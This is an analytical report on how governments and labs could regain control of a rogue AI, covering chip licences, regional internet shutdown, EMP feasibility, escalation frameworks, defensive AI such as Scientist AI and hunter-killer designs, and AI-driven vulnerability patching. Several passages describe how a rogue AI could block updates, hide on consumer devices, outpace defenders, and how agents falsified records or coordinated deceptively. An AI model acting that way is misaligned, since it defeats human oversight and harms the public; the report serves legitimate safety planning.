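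CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to close the remaining gaps, mostly to make the hardware resist tampering. Later work has largely been on designs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed a more flexible mechanism to support international agreements on AI, and Petrie's off-switch is also only a design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that leading AI chips still lack a dedicated security module and that Nvidia's chips use a broader-purpose processor. Chip companies have little commercial reason to change this, because tighter security can delay a product or make it run slower.

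Location tracking is closer to widespread use. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

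Nvidia later said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Tracking would help authorities find a data centre whose power they needed to cut, but it would not stop a chip from running.

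Nobody can add a security module to a chip that has already left the factory. CNAS suggested that firmware updates could put an early version of the licence on chips for export. For chips already in use, the owner would have to install such an update, and a rogue AI in control of the machine might block it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that well-resourced actors may be able to tamper with licences that exist only in firmware. The CNAS proposal is mainly for data-centre chips, so it would not cover an AI system small enough to run on gaming computers. Licences would become useful only gradually, as new chips replaced old ones.

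### Disconnecting a region

Governments can order network operators to cut a country off from the rest of the internet. Egypt's government took almost the whole country offline for about five days during the protests of early 2011.

Disconnection would slow a rogue AI's spread and separate its copies inside the region from those outside, but copies on both sides would keep running. Gruetzemacher also warns that such a measure would work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can identify and control, and a sophisticated system may have moved onto consumer devices.

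The harm would grow quickly. Payments, traffic control, public safety and industrial plants all use the internet, and Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days of disruption could break supply chains and cause severe shortages. Defenders would also find it harder to send out security updates or work with colleagues abroad, and chips that need operating licences would stop working once they could no longer renew them.

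### Could an electromagnetic pulse stop a rogue AI?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined the most drastic measures because, as he told Vox, people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

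The first measure was a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon detonated in space. It creates high voltages in wires on the ground, which can damage attached electronics. Its electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and destroy a small component.

A single pulse can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets a weak field. Only about 100,000 km² gets at least three-quarters of the maximum. The number of detonations needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's land at that strength is therefore:

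- Earth's land area: about 150,000,000 km²
- One-tenth of it: 15,000,000 km²
- Detonations: 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

Covering all the land would take about 1,500 weapons. Vermeer accepts that the United States might have enough for a short list of targets, such as one country's data centres. But if defenders know where the data centres are, cutting the power to those sites would do far less damage.

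Even 150 detonations might not disable the AI system. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field tenfold, so the same small wire would carry 50 volts. Large data centres may have this kind of protection, and the partial protection against static electricity in many modern devices also helps. Vermeer sees no practical way, short of setting off a real pulse, to find out how much equipment would fail.

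Power grids are more exposed, because long wires pick up more energy. A pulse could therefore cut off everyone's electricity, including the AI system's, without damaging its servers. If the system survived on backup power or in shielded robots, people would have crippled the communications they needed to fight back.

Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because the United States would be using nuclear weapons to disable other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer warns that without prior communication this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He doubts that all the conditions for success could be met together, and I can find no version of the calculation in which the plan would work.

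### Could anyone shut down the whole internet?

Engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Satellites and large companies' private networks provide further routes. Some exchange points carry far more traffic than others, so a serious disruption is more plausible than a complete shutdown. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

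Disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic might be more feasible, at least temporarily, but it would require control over organisations in several countries. Some of those systems also exist mainly for human convenience, so a capable AI system might manage without them even though people would struggle.

A network shutdown would contain the AI system without removing it. Copies would still be running on the machines they had reached, and could spread again once the connections returned. People would have to find and delete them first, and organise that work without the internet. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting any containment measure too early puts defenders back where they started. Leaving the network off or replacing the equipment would be safer, but he thinks governments are unlikely to accept either unless the damage is already close to existential.

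### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two cases as separate problems. A government needs a plan to contain the AI system, neutralise it and recover if control can still be regained, but if it can't, no response plan will help and the only useful work is done beforehand.

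He divides the extremely costly cases again, by cause:

- In accidental cases, no AI system is trying to escape control. Many systems might, for example, react to one another too fast for people to intervene. These call for circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge.
- In adversarial cases, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. These call for a series of harsher and harsher steps, each with proper authorisation. Every step stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

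The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks, cloud regions or robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, a government should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

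The risk of a false alarm raises that bar, so an automatic trigger suits one data centre much better than a national grid.

For cases where regaining control would otherwise be impossible, Gruetzemacher wants to change the physical conditions in advance so that people could do it. He suggests robots whose hardware stops working unless people regularly authorise it, and power stations with a physical off-switch that no hacker can override. He also wants reserves of food and medicine, because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the population can survive it.

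The distinction is more useful for planning than during a crisis, when officials may be unable to tell whether they can still regain control. If they wrongly decide they can't, they could give up too soon. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework also doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, falsified records as an adversary would, though their apparent aim was only to learn how a test worked.

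### Would more research improve the options?

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that planning has to happen before the crisis, and that prevention is most important.

Vermeer's first conclusion does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, or anything that would require long negotiations with other countries. He calls his analysis preliminary and asks for research into other options. He also looked at AI tools that would hunt a rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, which he considers more promising but highly speculative.

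Vermeer is more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, written with Heitzenrater, which argues that even an AI system far more intelligent than people would have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. Engineers could base safeguards on those limits, leaving the system with less reliable methods, such as persuading people to help it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on this work, points out that such safeguards would also protect against a bad actor or rogue state whose AI system obeyed its orders.

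This is a good argument for research, mostly on keeping an AI system out of critical infrastructure. It does little to show that anyone could remove a system that had already spread. Research could most clearly improve shutdown itself in the case of chip licences, because the main obstacles there are engineering and incentives. More research on electromagnetic pulses would not remove the risk of retaliation.

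The case for planning early is the strongest of the three, since it holds whether or not better tools arrive. Vermeer ruled out slow, cooperative measures because he assumed nobody had prepared them. If governments agree on them in advance, they become available in a crisis. Gruetzemacher reaches similar conclusions about preparation, but he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their conclusions are not entirely independent.

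Prevention deserves priority if a worldwide rogue AI would be nearly unstoppable, but narrow measures such as revoking credentials take so few resources that they are worth preparing anyway.

### Which plans other governments need to know about

A company can keep secret most of its plans for revoking credentials or cutting power. Publishing them would help an attacker, and a foreign government is unlikely to mistake a suspended account for an act of war, even if it hasn't seen the plans.

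Cutting international connections is different because a sudden loss of cable traffic could look like the start of a cyberattack or an invasion. Neighbouring countries need to know in advance what warning they would get and how they could check that the emergency was real. The general procedure can be public, but the list of connections is better shared only with the governments concerned. In the exercise described by Smith and colleagues, participants wanted China's help, which would come faster if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on what to do. The two governments could give the warning through their planned channel for AI incidents.

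Nuclear-armed states would have to agree on any plan to use an electromagnetic pulse before anyone carried it out. But an agreed exception for AI emergencies would give a state planning a real first strike an excuse to launch. Since the pulse probably wouldn't work, governments have more to gain from ruling it out together.

Chip licences need public rules about who holds the keys and when the holders may refuse to renew a licence. Otherwise foreign buyers could reasonably see the licence as a weapon against their economies. Petrie's proposal to divide control of the keys would help. If any three of five countries could renew a licence together, no single country could shut down another's chips, but three countries could still stop a rogue AI by refusing to renew. The design could also be public, because Petrie's main version stores no secret on the chip and only the signing keys would have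 to stay secret.

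## Using AI systems to fight hostile AI

Even if a government could cut the networks a rogue AI uses to spread, people would still have to find and delete every copy, and the AI might work much faster than they do. Defensive AI, meaning any AI system built or deployed to detect, block or remove hostile AI activity, could take on some of that work. Some defensive AI only raises an alarm, while the most speculative kind would chase a rogue AI from computer to computer.

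### Bengio's argument

In his 2023 essay, Bengio imagined attacks that no human team could plan. In one, an army of AI "trolls" studies people's online lives and then talks each of them into a political opinion or an action. In another, millions of computer viruses attack in coordination. His argument for using AI against such attacks has five steps:

1. AI systems that surpass people in many important abilities may one day attack them.
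2. Existing cyber defences assume human attackers, so these attacks would overwhelm them.
3. Defenders therefore need help that also surpasses human intelligence.
4. Nobody knows how to build such a helper and guarantee that it is safe. Its operators could lose control of it, or someone could seize it.
5. Researchers should therefore work urgently on safe defensive AI. They should also keep any advances in AI capability to themselves, so that their systems stay ahead of rogue AIs built from published research.

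The argument for using AI to fight hostile AI depends on the claim that defenders need a helper as capable as the attacker. Bengio says only that this "seems logical", and for some defences it's false. A backup disk in a locked cupboard survives a cyberattack however clever the attacker is. The claim is more convincing when an attacker changes its methods faster than people can respond. Even then, the helper may only need to beat the attacker at one task, such as finding the attacker's copies of itself.

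### What the designs take in and put out

Four designs cover most of what researchers have proposed:

| Design | What it takes in | What it puts out | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow detector | Activity logs, network traffic or a model's written reasoning | An alarm or a risk score | In use |
| Scientist AI | A question, or an action that another AI system proposes | The probability that an answer is true or that the action causes harm | Mostly theory |
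| Digital vermin | Access to any computer it can break into | Copies of itself that use up computing power | Concept only |
| Hunter-killer AI | Access to computers that a rogue AI has taken over | The same computers without the rogue AI | Concept only |

A narrow detector is the easiest of these to keep under control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit the danger from an AI system: restrict its knowledge to one field, restrict what it can do, or let it plan only a short way ahead. A detector that can only raise alarms has little power to cause harm, but someone else has to act on them. A detector that learned from past attacks may also miss a new kind, and an attacker who obtains a copy can practise evading it.

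### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is Bengio's attempt to build a highly capable helper with no goals. He compares it to a psychologist who can understand how a sociopath thinks without behaving like one, according to heise's *AI pioneer Bengio founds organization for AI safety*. Companies usually train AI models to imitate human writing and then reward them for results people approve of. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose.

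Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a different process:

1. Software labels the training data so that "a newspaper said the bridge is safe" is a separate statement from "the bridge is safe". The model can then learn why people make claims without treating the claims as facts.
2. Researchers train a Predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the data. They never reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so training gives it no reason to influence events.
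3. Separate code, called the Guardrail, asks the Predictor how much an answer or action would increase the risk of a particular harm. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the code blocks it.

The Guardrail measures risk in log-odds, which are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) for a harm with probability *p*. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and two actions each make the harm one percentage point more likely:

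- From 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so the Guardrail blocks the action.
- From 50% to 51%, they rise by 0.04, so the Guardrail allows it.

This could be a problem in a crisis, when the risk of disaster may already be near 50%. If 20 actions each added 0.04 to the log-odds of disaster, the risk would rise from 50% to about 69%, even though none of them reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up, and suggest setting a risk budget for the whole series of actions.

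The Guardrail also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. That makes sense when a chatbot is about to give dangerous advice, but a defender who does nothing during an attack may lose the power grid. The 2026 paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. He said in its launch statement that LawZero grew out of a new scientific direction he took in 2023. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

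Its main result so far is the mathematical safety argument in the 2026 paper. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit even with the Guardrail in place. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found at any level of training error before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody can directly calculate either number for a real system. Tests could show that *R* is too high, but tests alone could not prove that it is low.

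Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm would require it to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They call this only an illustration, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent. If one shared misunderstanding with a 1% chance of occurring could cause all 10,000 errors, the chance of the harm would be about 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption *R* is unknown. The proof also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could do just as much damage.

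LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Scientist AI as the ideal way to monitor the most advanced AI systems. Its safety argument doesn't yet support that claim, because it excludes questions designed to fool the Predictor, and a hostile AI being monitored would have many chances to ask them. Bengio and colleagues expect their data labelling to give some protection, since the Predictor would treat a hidden instruction as something that someone wrote and not as an order. They leave testing this to future work. The safety argument also excludes deliberate misuse and any larger system that uses the Predictor to take actions.

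LawZero has also run experiments on existing models. In one, described in LawZero's *Research*, researchers disturbed the internal signals of language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance is common in training, so a model might be able to use it to detect that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about existing models, but the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

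The prototype will also have to become much more capable. Bengio said at LawZero's launch that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the system it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to demonstrate the method first with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues predicted that Scientist AI would become safer as it gained computing power, but nobody has tested this on either the prototype or a larger version.

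LawZero is more open than Bengio's 2023 plan, which would have kept many defensive methods confidential. Publishing the safety argument makes sense because outsiders can look for mistakes in its assumptions. LawZero would have more reason to keep a finished guardrail's parameters and thresholds secret, because attackers could use them to evade it.

Scientist AI can block an AI system's actions only if that system's operator has installed it, so it could not stop a rogue AI running on stolen computers. It could still help the people fighting one by predicting what the rogue AI would do next or estimating the harm from a planned response.

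### Digital vermin and hunter-killer AI

Vermeer considered two tools for fighting a rogue AI on the computers it had reached. One is digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would spread from machine to machine and run useless calculations to use up computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into computers and rewrite their own code to survive on different machines, faster than the rogue AI could remove them.

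People would also want a way to switch off digital vermin after the crisis. Vermeer treats an off switch as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it first. But without a switch, defenders would have a second self-copying program to remove, and hospitals and banks would be short of computing power until it was gone.

A hunter-killer AI would find the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. If it worked, owners could get their computers back, so it would do less collateral damage than digital vermin. But it would also have to do more than digital vermin, because it would need to break into computers, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control throughout.

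### Can a defensive AI be both controlled and strong enough?

Vermeer doubts that a hunter-killer AI could both defeat a rogue AI and remain under control. The rogue AI can act without permission, copy itself freely and try anything that might work. People could require the hunter-killer AI to wait for approval, stay on certain networks or have another AI check each of its actions. Each restriction makes an accident less likely but also gives the rogue AI more time or a place to hide. Removing the restrictions risks creating a second rogue AI.

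The defenders' main advantage is computing power. They could give a hunter-killer AI whole data centres, while a fugitive AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices and fight those devices' defences to keep it. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes an AI system more capable.

The numbers below are invented, but show how this could work. They count computing power in data-centre chips:

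| | Rogue AI | Defensive AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 50,000 stolen home computers | 20,000 data-centre chips |
| Power of each machine | 0.05 | 1 |
| Total power | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Share it can use | 50%, because of slow connections and the need to hide | 20%, because of human controls |
| Usable power | 1,250 | 4,000 |

The defensive AI has 3.2 times as much usable power as the hostile AI, even though its controls waste 80% of its capacity. The two would be equal only if the controls wasted almost 94%.

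That lead could disappear quickly. If the rogue AI doubled its stolen computing power every day, it would catch up in about 40 hours. It would catch up at once if it took over a data centre with 3,000 chips and could use them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to steal computing power, because OpenAI was already supplying it. A hostile state with its own data centres wouldn't have to either, so the advantage is weakest against the best-funded attackers.

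Extra chips also don't help if the delay comes from people. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each deletion and the rogue AI can copy itself in one minute, the defensive AI will fall behind however powerful it is. People could save time by approving a deletion method once and letting the defensive AI apply it to every infected machine, but a mistake in the method would affect all of those machines.

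The defensive AI also has a harder job, because it has to find every copy while the rogue AI needs only one to survive. If the defensive AI cleaned 99% of the 50,000 computers, 500 copies would remain. If those copies doubled every day, the rogue AI would be back to its original size in less than a week.

How long defenders stay ahead also depends on whether the rogue AI can improve itself. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* describes a scenario in which a fugitive AI decides not to build a more capable successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. Defenders could then catch up or pull ahead, but they would face the same problem when they built a stronger defensive AI.

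### What else could go wrong

A hunter-killer AI would be a cyberweapon, since the skills it needs to enter a computer and delete a rogue AI would also let it delete a hospital's records. A thief could remove its restrictions and use it for such attacks. A rogue AI might not have to break into a laboratory to steal one, because the hunter-killer would send copies of itself to computers the rogue AI already controlled. Keeping the main model in a data centre and sending out only small, limited programs would reduce this risk, though the programs would have to stay in contact with the data centre.

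Attackers could also benefit from stealing Scientist AI. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported Bengio's warning that people could misuse even a safe method. An accurate estimate of how much harm an action would cause can help an attacker choose a target as well as help others prevent harm.

A defensive AI might help the rogue AI it was supposed to fight. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio explained that AI agents trained to seek rewards have reason to cooperate when their goals overlap. In his 2023 plan, several laboratories would share their advances so that any rogue AI would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. If those systems were trained in similar ways, they might share the same flaws. Defenders would be safer with systems trained by different methods, or with a Predictor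 that has no goals.

Research on defensive AI could also make AI more capable in general. This is partly deliberate, since Bengio wants defensive systems to surpass rogue ones, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio proposes keeping such advances inside the laboratories. Attackers would benefit if one leaked, so a laboratory would do less harm by starting with detectors, which do not need to surpass the best existing models at everything.

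Finally, RAND's tools would act on computers without their owners' consent. A hunter-killer AI might crash a factory's machines or delete evidence that investigators needed to identify who was responsible. If it crossed a border, another government could mistake it for an attack. If it was released in response to a false alarm, it would do all this damage without stopping any threat.

Owners could instead agree in advance to let a defensive AI scan their computers and remove hostile programs, as many already do with antivirus software. The defensive AI then wouldn't need to break in. AI that repairs software flaws can work with an owner's consent in the same way. The rogue AI could still hide on computers whose owners had refused. Governments would have to decide who could authorise entry to those computers, and agree with other countries on what to do about computers abroad.

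## Hardening software and infrastructure against AI-driven hacking

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both built large programmes that used AI models to find software flaws, so that owners could repair the flaws before anyone attacked. The models found flaws far faster than people could fix them.

### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files. Getting rid of one usually takes five steps:

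1. Discovery: someone finds a suspected flaw.
2. Validation: an expert reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
3. Private disclosure: the finder tells the people who maintain the software, but not the public.
4. Repair: the maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Installation: everyone who uses the software updates it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), people who find a software vulnerability conventionally publish its details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. The delay gives users time to update. But releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw.

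AI speeds up the attacker's whole job, which is to find one flaw and write a program that exploits it. Defenders have to complete all five steps, and AI helps much less with the steps that depend on people acting. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a genuine bank website. The maintainers have patched wolfSSL, but a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adopts the new version and its owner installs it.

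Attackers' tools are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on two simulated network attacks, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at one 32-step simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, and a real network may have staff who notice the attack and respond.

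### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final in *SoK*. Seven of the original 42 teams took part, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real software.

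The organisers planted most of the flaws. They based these on past flaws but wrote new ones, so that the AI models couldn't have learned the answers in training. A patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Teams lost points for slow or inaccurate work.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different challenges, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

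DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof of a flaw without a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Total spending was about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired. This overstates the cost of repair alone, because the money also paid for finding the real flaws and for several teams' work on the same planted ones. Even so, it is within the range that companies pay outside researchers just for reporting a flaw.

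The final was easier than real maintenance in two ways. The organisers supplied programs for feeding test inputs into the software, which many real projects lack. A patch only had to fix the flaw without breaking the software's functions in tests, whereas maintainers must also accept a real patch and users must install it. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for work on software in use. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

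### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had not released the model publicly because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Within about a month, the organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser.

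By July the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and a count of flaws found is weak evidence of how much safer anyone is.

Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to assess. Anyone can read open-source code, including attackers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reported Bengio's warning that AI can now search it for weaknesses far faster than people can. The counts that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November show where the work piles up:

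| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of all the candidates. The gap between candidates and patches is growing. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's count of candidates rose by 11,813 and its count of patches by 208, or about 57 new candidates for every patch.

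VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

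Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, since the ledger contains more duplicates than fixes. Anthropic's definition partly explains this, because it counts a finding as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The 94.2% could therefore be accurate but higher than the share of findings that are useful.

Repairs to open-source software are slow because volunteers maintain much of it. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies using Anthropic's models on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

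The backlog is itself a security risk. Anthropic has almost 33,000 unreported candidate flaws because people can't check them fast enough. Many may be false or duplicates, but anyone who stole the list would still learn many places to look for flaws. For flaws it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing useful to an attacker. Outsiders can later check the details against it.

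In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free scans to projects that sign up. Projects that join at least want the reports, but VulnCheck objects that maintainers must still check them.

### What Daybreak has produced

OpenAI launched a rival programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. The company claimed that its Codex Security tool had already helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws (Quartz, 2026).

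In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak meant to spare maintainers the extra work. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, checking what the AI finds and writing patches. The running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* show 2,055 issues reported across 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 23% of the issues reported.

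That is almost twice the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers have patched, which suggests that sending a patch with the report helps. But the comparison is loose, because projects apply to join Patch the Planet, so their maintainers may be more willing to accept fixes, and because not every "issue" is a vulnerability. Even with paid engineers, two-thirds of the issues were still unpatched.

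### Who received access

Nolan reported that the first companies in Glasswing were all American technology firms. The Bank of England had to press Anthropic to give British banks access, and Bengio asked, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?"

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, but this approach does less for a small water company with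 its own outdated control system.

In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access and let a wider range of defenders apply for the lower two. The highest level is for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and payments between banks. CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the organizations at this level, so the government can influence whether a foreign grid operator gets to use the least restricted models.

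OpenAI has spread access further, partly through intermediaries. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security and consulting firms that may use OpenAI's models to protect their customers, though the customers don't get direct access. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. A week later it said it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, its models for general defensive work.

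*OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (Axios, 2026) points out that critical infrastructure services have long lacked the money, staff and time for cyber defence. A utility with nobody to install patches gains little from a model that finds more flaws, so the training and technical support may help it more than the model.

### Where faster repair helps most

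Suppose a developer releases a patch on day 2 and an attack appears on day 5. If users patch half of the remaining machines every *h* days, the share still exposed when the attack appears is 0.5^(3/*h*):

- Half patched every 10 days: 0.5^0.3 ≈ 81% exposed
- Half patched every day: 0.5^3 = 12.5% exposed

Changing the dates shows which delays matter most:

| Patch released | Attack appears | Exposed if half are patched every 10 days | Exposed if half are patched every day |
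| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 2 | Day 5 | 81% | 12.5% |
| Day 1 | Day 5 | 76% | 6% |
| Day 2 | Day 3 | 93% | 50% |
| Day 2 | Day 1 | 100% | 100% |

Releasing the patch a day earlier lowers exposure by only 5 percentage points if installation is slow, while installing it faster lowers exposure by 69 points. But if AI helps attackers strike on day 3, half the machines are exposed even with fast installation, and no installation speed helps if the attack comes before the patch is released.

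The example also assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch. If 20% of machines can't be updated, exposure on day 5 is 30% even with fast installation. Those machines are often medical devices or old industrial equipment, where an attack can do physical harm.

Research is therefore most useful for validating reports of flaws, writing patches and especially installing them. Finding more flaws helps little while tens of thousands of possible flaws remain unchecked.

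Operators often have good reason to delay installing patches. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A power station may also be able to restart its control system only during planned maintenance. Better automated tests could show whether a patch breaks anything else, and better update systems could install it in stages and reverse it if something goes wrong. Engineers could also design control systems that accept updates without stopping.

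### Slower defences

Other defences can stop an attack that arrives before the patch, or limit its damage. Most take years to put in place.

The quickest way to harden software is to stop exposing code to attackers unnecessarily. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH, a remote login program, that strangers could reach before logging in, even where administrators had excluded the feature it served. The maintainers moved the checks earlier and cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth. Any unknown flaws in the blocked code are now harder to exploit, without anyone having to find them first.

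In older languages such as C, a program can accidentally write data outside the space set aside for it, which an attacker may be able to use to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java block most of these errors automatically. Rewriting old software in these languages is slow, though AI can help, and it doesn't remove other kinds of flaw. Of the 18 real flaws that teams found in DARPA's final, 12 were in Java code.

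Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code does what its specification requires. In 2009, researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 4.9 million lines of Wireshark, one of the programs in DARPA's final, would take about 11,000 person-years.

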